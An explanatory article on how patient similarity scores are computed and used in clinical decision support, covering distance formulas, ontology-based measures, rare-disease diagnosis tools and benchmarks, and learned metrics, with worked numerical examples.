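# Patient similarity scores in clinical decision support: how they are computed and used, and the risks of relying on them

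## What a patient similarity score is

A patient similarity score is a number that measures how alike two patients' medical records are. Researchers and software makers compute these scores from electronic health records (EHRs), which contain a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs, notes and visits, mostly to find past patients who resemble the one a doctor is treating. Software that finds these patients while the doctor is making a decision is a kind of clinical decision support.

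A cardiologist might consider adding a drug for a 62-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and lupus, an autoimmune disease that can itself damage the heart and kidneys. If every trial of the drug excluded people with lupus or with kidneys as weak as hers, the trials don't show whether it would help her. Sharafoddini, Dubin and Lee (2017), in *Patient Similarity in Prediction Models Based on Health Data*, name comorbidity, or having several diseases at once, as one of the main reasons why the results of large population studies don't apply to many real patients. The cardiologist can still look at what happened to similar patients. Brown (2016), in *Patient Similarity*, recommends this approach particularly when no trial data exist for the characteristics of the index patient, the one being treated. Brown also warns that such evidence is observational, meaning that doctors chose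 the past treatments rather than assigning them at random.

Answering the cardiologist's question takes a handful of steps, and at each one somebody has to decide something that the data do not settle.

### From the record to a ranked list

A Norwegian tool is a good running example because its developers recorded who made which decisions. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* (Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which uses a national registry of back operations. For a patient considering surgery for a slipped disc or a narrowed spinal canal, it finds similar people who had the operation and reports how they were doing a year later.

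Someone first has to choose which items in the record to compare. For the woman with lupus, these might include her age, a measure of kidney function, how strongly her heart pumps and the drugs she already takes. The Norwegian team started with everything the registry recorded before surgery and measured how much each item contributed to a prediction model. They then reviewed a shortlist with two experienced surgeons and a lawyer, considering clinical relevance and whether a product could legally use each item, and kept 22 items. This was more careful than most of the studies that Sharafoddini and colleagues reviewed, which used an arbitrary list or whatever items were available.

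The chosen items must then become numbers on comparable scales. A blood test with a typical value of 150 would swamp a yes-or-no item coded 0 or 1, so the usual remedy is to standardise each item by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each item then measures how far the patient is from average. Categories also need numeric codes. The Norwegian team coded married as 1, cohabiting as 2 and living alone as 3, which places a married person twice as far from someone living alone as from someone cohabiting. Missing values need to be filled in too. The registry had no entry for muscle weakness in about 85% of the slipped-disc cases, and the team treated a blank as normal strength. This assumes that surgeons record weakness only when they find it.

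Changes over time are harder to compare. *Patient Similarity Analysis with Longitudinal Health Data* (Allam, Dittberner et al., 2020) reviewed 125 papers and found that they share a workflow of reducing each patient's history to a simpler representation, choosing a way to compare patients, and then applying an algorithm. Simplifying the history can discard a lot of information. For example, a patient whose kidneys are failing and a patient whose kidneys are recovering may have the same average test result for the year.

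The next step is to compare the patients, which requires a formula and usually a set of weights. *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders* describes a tool for physiotherapists that scores each pair of patients from 0 to 1. In its worked example, mental distress has a weight of 8, the number of pain sites a weight of 2, and three other items a weight of 4 each. Two patients who don't match at all on the number of pain sites but match perfectly on everything else score 0.91. If the mismatch is on mental distress instead, they score 0.64. People set these weights, but weights can also come from a medical ontology (a structured vocabulary of diseases and symptoms) or from training on data, as later sections explain.

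Once the software has scored every past patient, it sorts them by score. Designers often add hard limits, which exclude people however well they match otherwise. The Norwegian tool accepts only people who are the same sex as the patient, within five years of the patient's age, and within five points of the patient on a 100-point disability scale.

Someone then has to choose k, the number of nearest neighbours to keep. The Norwegian computer scientists and surgeons settled on 50 after discussion, and within their limits the software found 50 for 97% of test cases. A larger k makes the group's averages more stable but includes people who are less like the patient. In one study from the 2017 review, predictions of heart failure improved as the neighbourhood grew from 20 to 200 patients and got worse after that, but no single number is best for every disease and database. Unless the designers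 limit how different a match can be, the software will return 50 "similar" patients for the woman with lupus even if nobody in the database is much like her.

The last step is to display the neighbours' treatments and outcomes. The Norwegian team suggests showing either averages or the shares of patients who recovered, improved, stayed the same or got worse. *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction* instead lists the ten most similar patients, with a green, orange or red light for how each fared over five years. In its example, four of the ten have an orange or red light. This is weak evidence, because a standard confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 17% to 69%. The doctor can also open the timeline of a single similar patient. The published example is a patient who did well, and it is meant to show what that person did to get there. Choosing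 to display a success story is also a decision, and one timeline cannot establish that the person's efforts caused the result.

Software can also use the neighbours to make a prediction before anyone sees them. The simplest method averages their outcomes, so if 15 of 50 neighbours died within a year, the index patient's predicted risk of dying within a year is 30%. Alternatively, the software can fit a new statistical model to the neighbours' data alone and apply it to the index patient.

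### Two formulas and a small example

Once each record is a row of numbers, it marks a point in space, with one dimension per item. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two such points. For patients $x$ and $y$ with $n$ items each:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

A distance of zero means two patients are identical on every item, and larger distances mean they are less alike. The Norwegian tool uses a related measure, Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences without squaring them.

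Cosine similarity treats each record as an arrow from the origin and measures the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1, when the arrows representing two patients point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* uses cosine similarity because it has fixed limits, is easy to interpret and works with variables that are not continuous measurements.

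Both formulas can give an answer that looks wrong. In *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity*, Kim and Dubin (2026) repeat an example from research on classifying texts, with three rows, A = (1, 2, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (1, 2, 2). In a medical version, the numbers could be hospital admissions last year, a grade for breathlessness and a grade for kidney disease. A is the index patient. C has the same admissions and breathlessness as A, plus kidney disease. B had no admissions, is less breathless than A and, like A, has no kidney disease.

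| Comparison with A | B | C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values exactly shared | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | C |
| Cosine similarity | 0.894 | 0.745 | B |
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 2.00 | B |
| Manhattan distance | 2 | 2 | tie |

Kim and Dubin suggest that most people would pick C, which shares two of A's three values. But B has the higher cosine similarity to A. B is also nearer by Euclidean distance, because squaring makes one difference of two points add more to the distance than two differences of one point. If the hospital recorded kidney disease on a scale a quarter the size, C would become (1, 2, 0.5). The distance from A to C would fall to 0.5, the cosine would rise to 0.976, and C would be nearer than B by both formulas, even though the patients were the same.

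Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the arrows. A patient at (2, 4, 0), with twice A's admissions and twice the grade of breathlessness, has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with A. Standardising the data first does not remove the problem, because a mildly abnormal patient and a severely abnormal one still score 1 if their results depart from the average in the same proportions.

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that meets certain conditions, though people often use the word for any patient similarity score. *Patient Similarity in the Era of Precision Medicine* (Boniolo, Campaner and Carrara, 2021) sets out these conditions. The distance is never negative, is zero from a thing to itself, and is the same in both directions. Going from one point to another through a third is also never shorter than going direct. Euclidean distance meets all of these conditions. One minus the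 cosine, a common way to turn cosine into a distance, fails the last. For three arrows at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from each arrow to the next is 0.29, while the direct distance from the first to the third is 1.

Boniolo and colleagues argue that similarity between patients also breaks these rules. In their example against symmetry, one patient's closest match is a second, but the second's closest match is a third. This is weak evidence against symmetry, because ordinary distances do the same thing. Among people aged 60, 64 and 65, the 60-year-old's nearest neighbour is 64, and the 64-year-old's nearest neighbour is 65. Their case against the last condition is better. One patient may resemble a second in the heart, and the second may resemble a third in the immune system, without the first and third having anything in common.

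### Similar in some respect

That last example points to the basic difficulty with patient similarity. Two patients can be similar only in particular respects. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in 1972 using luggage at an airport. A bystander notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going, so each would sort the same bags differently. In medicine, doctors have matched patients by blood group for more than a century. That match is vital for a transfusion, but nobody would use it to predict the course of heart failure.

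So a score that works well for prognosis (predicting what will happen) can fail for choosing a treatment. Two past patients might each have had the same risk of dying within a year as the woman with lupus, one with a very weak heart and sound kidneys, the other with a moderately weak heart and kidneys as poor as hers. A score tuned to predict death may put both near the top of her list, which is fine for prognosis. But if the drug in question leaves the body through the kidneys, the first patient's experience with it could be badly misleading.

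The Norwegian tool has the same limitation in a milder form. Its weights come from a model that predicts disability a year after surgery. For patients with a narrowed spinal canal, the disability score before surgery had an importance of 5.1 in that model, while having another relevant disease had an importance of 0.0 to one decimal place. Having lupus and heart failure would therefore barely lower a patient's similarity to otherwise healthy people. That may do no harm when the score is used to predict back-related disability, but it would make the score a poor way to judge the risk of the anaesthetic. The registry also includes only people who had an operation, so the tool cannot show how similar patients fare without one.

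Some designers let users adjust how much each aspect of similarity counts. *A Patient Similarity Network (CHDmap) to Predict Outcomes After Congenital Heart Surgery* describes a distance with four parts, covering heart-scan measurements, diagnoses, the patient's state before surgery and the surgery itself. Clinicians can change the weight of each part to suit the task. A workshop of the American Medical Informatics Association, reported in *Recommendations for patient similarity classes* (2020), proposed that researchers at least say whether they mean similarity of features, outcomes, exposures such as past treatments, or a mixture. Manuilova, Bossenz and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Understanding of the Concept of Patient Similarity in Cancer Research*, still saw no consensus on how to determine patient similarity.

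### Discrimination, calibration and over-reliance

There is no correct answer to how alike two people are, so researchers usually judge a similarity score by the predictions made from it. Two properties matter, and a method can have one without the other.

Discrimination is how well the predictions rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If every patient who had the outcome is paired with every patient who did not, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome had the higher predicted risk. For example, if two patients died, with predicted risks of 80% and 40%, and three survived, with 60%, 30% and 10%, the ranking is right in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random predictions would give 0.5 on average. In the Norwegian study, the prediction model,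 which is separate from the similarity function, had an AUROC of 0.82 for success after surgery for a slipped disc and 0.72 for a narrowed spinal canal.

AUROC can make a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients die and the software flags 50, including 8 of the 10. It has caught 80% of the deaths and raised false alarms for only 4% of the survivors. Those rates look excellent, but 42 of the 50 alarms are false. The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects this because the curve plots the share of alarms that are right (precision) against the share of deaths caught (recall). Random guessing scores roughly the rate of the outcome. Kim and Dubin report an AUPRC of about 0.46 for predicting deaths in intensive care patients, 11% of whom died, so their model scored around four times as high as guessing would.

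Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what actually happens. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome, and if 40 do, the predictions are badly calibrated. Halving every risk in the example of five patients above would keep their order, and so the AUROC of 0.83, but it could change their treatment. A doctor who treats above a risk of 25% and waits below it would now wait on a patient whose risk had dropped from 40% to 20%. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A patient who died after a prediction of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum, and one who died after a prediction of 10% adds 0.81.

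Discrimination can improve while calibration gets worse. Kim and Dubin trained the weights in a cosine score on the outcome they wanted to predict. In simulated data where one patient in ten had the outcome, discrimination improved and calibration worsened, but the Brier score, which reflects both, improved overall. On real intensive-care data, the Brier score improved only from 0.0724 to 0.0716, well within the margin of error.

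Over-reliance occurs when a person accepts a system's wrong advice although their own judgement would have been right. For example, a system might give wrong advice in 20 cases out of 100. A doctor working alone would get 12 of those 20 right, but gets only 5 right after seeing the advice. In at least seven cases, the advice has led the doctor to replace a correct judgement with a mistake. Detecting this requires studying doctors as they use the system, because the system's AUROC cannot show it. A good overall result does not rule out over-reliance either, because the doctor may gain more correct judgements from the 80 cases of correct advice than they lose to over-reliance in the other 20.

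### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists were working on patient similarity well before hospitals had large digital archives. Case-based reasoning stores past problems with their solutions and adapts the solution of the closest one to a new problem. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Slade, 1991) describes it as a general approach to reasoning from experience. CASEY, a program from 1988, diagnosed heart conditions by adapting the known diagnoses of earlier patients. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), the standard account of the method, divides it into four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise it to fit, and retain the new case for next time. Much of the early appeal came from the contrast with expert systems, which applied one set of written rules to everybody. With case-based reasoning, a doctor could look at a retrieved case and judge whether it was relevant.

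The other source is the recommender system. Many music and film recommendations come from collaborative filtering, which finds people whose past ratings resemble a user's and suggests what those people liked. Patient similarity methods use much the same arithmetic, with medical records in place of ratings and predicted outcomes in place of recommendations.

By 2015 there was enough clinical work for a review by Sharafoddini and colleagues, who screened 1,339 articles and kept 22 that used explicit patient similarity to predict something about health. Eighteen used neighbours in the way described above, and 12 of those measured closeness with some form of distance. Heart disease and diabetes were the most common subjects. The datasets ranged from 41 patients to about 135,000, and three studies were tested on the same small public set of diabetes records. Of the studies that mentioned missing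 data, all but two dropped patients with incomplete records, which also removed them as possible neighbours. Only one study tested its predictions on patients from a later period.

A cardiologist needs to know whether a model built on similar patients beats one built on everybody. The reviewers counted only two of the 22 studies as comparing the two directly. One used 17,152 intensive-care records to predict death within 30 days, and the other used the insurance claims of about 15,000 people to predict the onset of diabetes. Both found an advantage for similarity. The count seems strict, because the review describes at least two more studies that included a population-wide model among their comparisons, but even with those the evidence is limited. One of them, on registration for kidney transplants, also favoured similarity. The other used some 51,000 operations to predict how long transplanted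 kidneys would last, and found no consistent advantage over the standard survival model.

In a later, narrower review, *Clinical prediction with localized modeling using similarity-based cohorts*, Cohen, McCall-Junkin and Brunson (2024) looked for studies that fit a separate statistical model to each patient's neighbours. They left out plain nearest-neighbour prediction because there was too much work on it to review. They found 27 studies, published between 1997 and 2022. They thought the approach could improve predictions while staying interpretable, but said it still needed rigorous comparisons with competing methods.

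## Similarity computed from medical ontologies

Distance formulas need numbers, but records describe most diseases with codes. The simplest way to compare two patients' codes is to count how many they share, but this misses similarities between related diseases. In ICD-10 (the International Classification of Diseases, tenth revision), dilated cardiomyopathy, a stretched and weakened heart muscle, is I42.0, and obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickened muscle that blocks blood flow, is I42.1. A program that counts exact matches gives a patient with one and a patient with the other a score of zero, the same as someone with asthma and someone with a broken wrist. Comparing only the first three characters, I42, matches the two patients but also treats them as identical to someone with alcoholic cardiomyopathy, I42.6.

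A medical ontology links each concept to more general ones through "is a" relations. For example, dilated cardiomyopathy is a cardiomyopathy, which is a heart abnormality. Software can use these links to measure the degree of similarity between two concepts by finding the most specific concept that covers both.

### Three vocabularies

The World Health Organization maintains ICD mainly for statistics on illness and death, and many countries use versions of it for billing. Each code has a single place in the hierarchy, so related conditions can end up far apart. For example, ICD-10 files cardiomyopathy after childbirth under pregnancy, as O90.3, away from the other cardiomyopathies. SNOMED CT is a much larger vocabulary meant for writing patient records, with more than 350,000 concepts, including symptoms, procedures, body parts and organisms. A SNOMED CT concept can have several parents,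 so one condition can count as both a heart disease and a complication of pregnancy.

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) describes patients' abnormalities, such as signs, symptoms and unusual test results, rather than the diseases that cause them. Robinson's lecture *Bioontologies* uses macrocephaly as an example. Its entry has an identifier, a definition (a head circumference above the 97th centile for age and sex), synonyms such as "big head", and the matching codes in SNOMED CT and other vocabularies. A companion database lists the abnormalities that occur in each disease and usually cites the publication that reported each association.

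### How close two concepts are

One way to score two concepts is by their depth in the hierarchy. The Wu-Palmer measure compares the depth of concepts $a$ and $b$ with the depth of $m$, the deepest concept that covers both:

$$\text{sim}_{WP}(a,b)=\frac{2\,\text{depth}(m)}{\text{depth}(a)+\text{depth}(b)}$$

If cardiomyopathy is on the third level and its dilated and hypertrophic forms are on the fourth, those two forms score 6/8, or 0.75. This measure's weakness is that depth depends on how finely the editors divided each branch. Inserting a level called "heart muscle disease" above cardiomyopathy would raise the score to 8/10, or 0.8, without any change in the patients.

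The alternative is to measure how specific a concept is by how rarely it occurs. The information content of a concept $c$ is

$$IC(c)=-\log_2 p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of patients who have $c$ or anything more specific under it. The concept at the top of the hierarchy covers everyone, so its information content is zero. Each halving of the frequency adds one.

Suppose a database holds 25,600 patients. One in four of them (6,400) has a heart abnormality, so the information content of "heart abnormality" is 2. Cardiomyopathy affects 400 patients (an information content of 6), dilated cardiomyopathy 200 (7) and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy 100 (8). A septal defect, which is a hole in the wall between two chambers of the heart, affects another 200 (7).

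The Resnik measure, from 1995, is the information content of the most informative concept that covers both $a$ and $b$. The Lin measure divides this by the average information content of the two concepts themselves:

$$\text{sim}_{Resnik}(a,b)=IC(m)\qquad\text{sim}_{Lin}(a,b)=\frac{2\,IC(m)}{IC(a)+IC(b)}$$

Here $m$ is the shared concept with the highest information content.

| Pair | Shared concept | Resnik | Lin |
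|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophic and dilated cardiomyopathy | Cardiomyopathy | 6 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and septal defect | Heart abnormality | 2 | 4/15 = 0.27 |

Both measures put the two cardiomyopathies closer together, as a cardiologist would. A later section explains why a score of 0.80 is still a poor reason to treat them alike. Lin is easier to interpret because it always runs from 0 to 1, but vague coding can raise the score. If a hospital recorded the first patient's condition only as "cardiomyopathy", its Lin similarity to dilated cardiomyopathy would rise from 0.80 to 0.92. Two patients recorded only as having a "heart abnormality" would score 1. Resnik gives that pair a 2, which better reflects how little is known about them.

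Information content also depends on who is in the database. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have cardiomyopathy, cardiomyopathy has an information content of 1, and the Resnik score for the same two patients drops from 6 to 1. Rare-disease tools usually count diseases instead of patients, so an abnormality that occurs in hundreds of rare diseases has a low information content even if few people have it.

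### From concepts to patients

Most patients have several codes, so the software needs a way to combine the scores. The usual method is the best-match average. For each of patient A's concepts, it finds the most similar concept in patient B's record, and then it averages these best scores:

$$\text{sim}(A\to B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{b\in B}\text{sim}(a,b)$$

Suppose Anna has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and deafness, and Ben has dilated cardiomyopathy, deafness and a septal defect. With Lin's measure, the best match for Anna's cardiomyopathy is Ben's, at 0.80, and her deafness matches his at 1, for an average of 0.90. Starting from Ben, those two scores are the same, but the best match for his septal defect is Anna's cardiomyopathy, at 0.27, so his average is 0.69. Schulz, Köhler and colleagues (2011) point out in *Exact score distribution computation for ontological similarity searches*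 that this formula is not symmetric. Designers who want a single number for the pair can average the two directions, which gives 0.79 here.

The plain average gives every concept equal weight. If one patient has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and high blood pressure and another has a septal defect and high blood pressure, they score 0.63 in the first patient's direction, mostly because they share a condition that half the database might have. Inverse-frequency weighting corrects this by giving rarer concepts more weight. With information content as the weight, high blood pressure counts 1 and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy counts 8, and the score falls to 0.35. Cosine similarity can be weighted too. Kim and Dubin describe a patient network by Lambert and colleagues that weighted it by inverse frequency or by the Wu-Palmer or Lin measure. All of these weights come from the hierarchy and the counts,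 without training a model.

Comparing patients with each other in this way is less common than comparing a patient with a disease. Slater and colleagues (2022) noted that researchers had widely used ontology similarity for tasks such as rare-disease diagnosis, but had only recently applied it to symptoms that software extracts from doctors' notes.

### Phenomizer and its significance test

The method suits rare-disease diagnosis because there are thousands of candidate diseases and no doctor has seen more than a few of them. In Phenomizer, which Köhler, Robinson and others released in 2009, the doctor enters the patient's abnormalities as HPO terms. The program uses Resnik similarity to compute the best-match average between those terms and the features of every disease in its database, and returns a ranked list of diseases.

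A disease with a long list of features has more chances to match any given symptom, so it tends to score higher for every patient. Phenomizer corrects for this with a significance test. For each disease, it calculates a p-value, which is the share of random sets of HPO terms, each the same size as the patient's set, that would score at least as high as the patient's. It then ranks diseases by p-value. For example, a patient might score 3.0 against a disease with 40 features and 2.8 against a disease with six. If one random set in 20 reaches 3.0 against the first disease, but only one in 1,000 reaches 2.8 against the second, the second ranks higher.

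The p-value is not the chance that the patient has the disease. Its calculation leaves out how common the disease is and assumes that all combinations of terms are equally likely, including many that no real patient would have.

Phenomizer originally estimated its p-values from 100,000 random sets. Schulz and colleagues worked out how to calculate them exactly. Checking every possible set of five terms would take about 10²² steps, but most terms contribute the same score as many others, and grouping them cuts the work to a few million steps. To test the method, the team created an artificial patient from each of 1,701 diseases, sometimes swapping in random terms or replacing a term with a vaguer one. Ranking by exact p-value beat ranking by raw score in every condition. But these patients were built from the database's own disease profiles, which makes them much easier to diagnose than real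 people.

Doctors still have to decide which terms to enter. *A 26-hour system of highly sensitive whole genome sequencing for emergency management* (2015) describes using Phenomizer for acutely ill infants. When many diseases tied, the team repeated the search with different but overlapping sets of terms. They might make a key feature mandatory, or drop features that seemed to come from a second disorder.

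Later tools use more of the available information. According to the 2020 review *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, BOQA accounts for irrelevant or imprecise terms and for how often each feature occurs in a disease, and PhenoTips also considers features the patient does not have. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes LIRICAL, one of its comparison tools, which estimates how much each feature counts for or against each diagnosis. The paper also describes PubCaseFinder, which compares the patient with published case reports as well as disease profiles, and so comes closest of these tools to matching patients with patients.

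### Tests on published cases

*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri et al., 2026) compared a tool called Exomiser with seven large language models on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. The cases came from Phenopacket Store, a collection of case reports that curators have translated into HPO terms. Exomiser normally combines a patient's symptoms with DNA data, but here it had only the HPO terms. It ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview.

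The comparison favoured Exomiser in some ways. Its developers were among the researchers, o1-preview dates from September 2024, and the language models received lists of HPO terms converted to text rather than doctors' own descriptions. Even so, 35.5% is low for a tool that many laboratories use. Exomiser does much better with DNA data. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier result in which it ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases. The two figures come from different cases and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that symptom matching is most useful for choosing among suspicious variants in a patient's genome.

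A bigger problem with most tests of this kind is that the curators who build disease profiles read the same case reports as the curators who build test sets. A paper about one patient can supply both the patient's symptoms and the profile that the software matches them to. In *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in a newer version of Phenopacket Store. The correct disease's profile cited the patient's own paper in about three-quarters of cases and came entirely from that paper in a fifth.

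The researchers removed every feature supported only by the paper describing that patient and ran the tools again on 2,227 test cases. Phenomizer's share of correct first choices fell from 44.8% to 12.2%, and LIRICAL's from 48.7% to 17.2%. To check that shorter profiles weren't the cause, the researchers instead removed the same number of comparable features that came from other papers in 597 cases, and accuracy hardly changed.

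These corrected figures probably underestimate accuracy for new patients. When a doctor sees someone with a disease that only one paper has described, that paper will be in the database, but the correction removes it. In 510 of the test cases, this left the correct disease with no profile, which made a right answer impossible. But Phenomizer's accuracy also fell from 37.2% to 15.8% in the cases where part of the profile remained, so much of its original accuracy came from the overlap. Reese and colleagues used an earlier version of the same collection, so the overlap may have helped Exomiser too.

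The experiment also raises doubts about whether the significance test helps. Ranking by the raw Resnik score, without p-values, put the correct disease first in 25.9% of cases after the correction, about twice Phenomizer's rate. With artificial patients, ranking by p-values had done better. Part of the gap may arise because the version of Phenomizer tested limits the number of terms in a search.

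In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, divided cases by how rare the disease was. They built a simple ontology method that sums the information content of the features a patient shares with a disease, and removed the overlap with the patient's own paper. They compared this method with several language models, of which DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best.

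| Study | Cases | Ontology method | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | All, overlap not removed | Exomiser 35.5% | o1-preview 23.6% |
| Jiang, Peng and colleagues | All, overlap removed | LIRICAL 17.2%, Phenomizer 12.2% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 16.6% |
| Jiang, Fu and colleagues | Diseases affecting at least 1 in 100,000 | Shared information content 31.4% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49.5% |
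| Jiang, Fu and colleagues | Rarer diseases | Shared information content 25.6% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro 22.4% |

The language model was well ahead for the less rare diseases. For the rarest, the difference was within the margin of error, and a stricter correction for shared sources cut the ontology method's score from 25.6% to 5.2%. Exomiser, again without DNA data, scored 21.2% and 13.3% on the two groups, below DeepSeek-V4-Pro on both. Its lead over language models in the earlier study therefore seems specific to older models.

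The language models' accuracy figures are also uncertain, because their training data may include the published cases. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, pooled 19 results from 15 studies and rated every one at high risk of bias, mostly for this reason. On average, the models ranked the correct disease first in 43.3% of cases, but the figure was 52.0% on one popular test set and 21.7% on Phenopacket Store. None of the studies followed new patients to see whether the software helped diagnose them.

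### What the codes leave out

An ontology score can use only the findings that someone entered. Phenomizer uses only the abnormalities that are present, so it treats a symptom that a doctor ruled out the same as one that nobody checked. The published tests probably understate this problem, because a doctor writing up a solved case knows which features to mention.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues found that short records reduced confidence more than accuracy. They treated a large gap between the scores of the top two diseases as a sign that the first was right. None of the 217 patients with one or two recorded abnormalities had a gap large enough to count as confident, compared with about a quarter of those with more than 15. Yet the top-ranked disease was right for 19.4% of the patients with one or two abnormalities, not far below the 24.0% for those with eight to eleven. A doctor who looked only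 at confident results would therefore see none for patients with so few symptoms on file, such as at a first appointment.

Coverage of diseases is also uneven. In the study of shared papers, the correct diseases had a median of 34 recorded features even after the correction, compared with 12 for all the diseases in the database. The test cases therefore came from unusually well-described diseases, and the tools may do worse on the rest. Unevenness of this kind also affects any similarity threshold. The results of *PhenUMA*, a tool that links genes and diseases through HPO, depended strongly on the structure of the ontology and on the chosen threshold.

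Even a complete and correct list of codes omits most of the detail. The term "macrocephaly" applies both to a child whose head circumference is barely above the 97th centile and to one whose head circumference is far above it. The HPO has terms for many abnormal laboratory results, but a term records only that the result was abnormal, not its value. A list of terms also doesn't show whether a patient's seizures began at birth or at age 40.

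Some vocabularies grade severity, but the similarity measures can't properly use the grades. ICD-10 has separate codes for the five stages of chronic kidney disease, N18.1 to N18.5, all directly under the same parent. The Wu-Palmer measure therefore gives stages 4 and 5 the same similarity as stages 1 and 5. A patient with almost normal kidneys would match the woman with lupus and weak kidneys as closely as a patient whose kidneys were slightly worse than hers. Information content doesn't help, because it reflects how common each stage is, not how severe it is.

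### Visible reasons and no training

Despite these limits, a doctor can see exactly why two patients matched. The software can report that Anna's hypertrophic cardiomyopathy matched Ben's dilated cardiomyopathy because both are cardiomyopathies, and that this contributed 0.80. If the doctor thinks the match is irrelevant, they can easily remove the term and search again. But the list of matching features can still mislead. It looks excellent when a patient's symptoms match a profile that came from the patient's own case report, even though that match is circular.

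Ontology methods also need no training cases, only a hierarchy, some counts and, for diagnosis, a profile of each disease. This matters most for diseases with very few known patients. The simple ontology method of Jiang, Fu and colleagues scored 31.4% on the less rare diseases and 25.6% on the rarest, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 49.5% to 22.4%. Models trained specifically for diagnosis can fare worse. MINT, a model described by Nguyen and colleagues, was right for 47.6% of patients whose diseases were in its training data and 7.0% of those whose diseases were not.

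These methods require manual curation instead of training. People have to read the case reports, choose the terms and keep the profiles up to date, which Nguyen and colleagues call labour-intensive and difficult to scale. Much of that work depends on very few people. In Phenopacket Store, 98.7% of the records were curated under a single contributor's account.

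## Similarity learned from patient data

Ontology methods take their weights from a hierarchy and from counts of how common each condition is. Neither reflects what happened to patients, so a diagnosis that halves someone's chance of survival may count for no more than a harmless one that is equally rare. A learned similarity score instead gets its weights from training on outcomes, on doctors' judgements of which patients are alike, or on the records alone.

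### Training on outcomes

Euclidean distance treats a difference of one standard deviation the same on every item. The Mahalanobis distance adds a matrix of weights, $M$:

$$d(x,y)^2=(x-y)^{\top}M\,(x-y)$$

If two patients differ by $u$ on one item and by $v$ on another, this equals $m_{11}u^2+m_{22}v^2+2m_{12}uv$. The weights $m_{11}$ and $m_{22}$ set how much each item counts by itself, and $m_{12}$ sets how the two differences combine.

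Suppose the items are heart weakness and kidney weakness, and the index patient is the woman with lupus. The table shows how many standard deviations weaker each past patient's heart and kidneys are than hers, followed by the squared distance under three choices of $M$.

| Past patient | Heart | Kidneys | Equal weights | Kidneys count four times | Heart and kidneys linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
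| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 1.6 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Nearest | | | D | B | C |

With equal weights and no link, the formula gives the ordinary squared Euclidean distance, and D is nearest. Raising $m_{22}$ from 1 to 4 makes B nearest, because B's kidneys are exactly as weak as hers. In the last column, both weights are 1 again but $m_{12}$ is −0.8, which shrinks the distance when both differences go in the same direction, so C is nearest. This is reasonable if weak hearts and weak kidneys usually occur together, since C may have the same illness at a later stage. But C is also the sickest of the three, which matters a great deal if the question is how long the woman will live.

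In the original Mahalanobis distance, $M$ is computed from the correlations between items, without using outcomes. A correlation of 0.8 between heart and kidney weakness would give the pattern in the last column. In metric learning, the formula is the same but $M$ is learned through training.

Sun, Wang and colleagues developed a version for patients, called locally supervised metric learning, around 2012. Each patient in the training data has a label, such as whether they died within a year. For each patient, the method finds the few nearest patients with the same label and the few nearest with a different label. It then chooses $M$ so that the squared distances to the different-label neighbours exceed those to the same-label neighbours by as much as possible.

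For example, suppose the woman with lupus is a past patient who died within a year, B also died and D survived. With equal weights, D's squared distance minus B's is 2 − 4, or −2, so D is closer even though B had the same outcome as her. When the kidneys count four times as much, the difference is 5 − 4, or +1, and B is closer. If the heavier weight helped in this way for most patients, training would give the kidneys a heavier weight. The scale of $M$ has to stay fixed during training, because multiplying every weight by ten would make the difference ten times larger without changing any patient's nearest neighbours.

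The method is "local" because only near neighbours affect the result, so two people who died of unrelated diseases can stay far apart despite having the same label.

*Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* describes a system that used this method to train a separate distance for each disease, because two patients may be very similar in their high blood pressure but quite different in their diabetes. The system had thousands of variables, which makes a full $M$ hard to train. Even 1,000 variables would need about 500,000 different weights. $M$ is therefore usually written as $WW^{\top}$, where $W$ is a much narrower matrix. For 1,000 variables, a $W$ with 20 columns has only 20,000 entries. Kim and Dubin's trained cosine score is simpler, with one weight for each variable.

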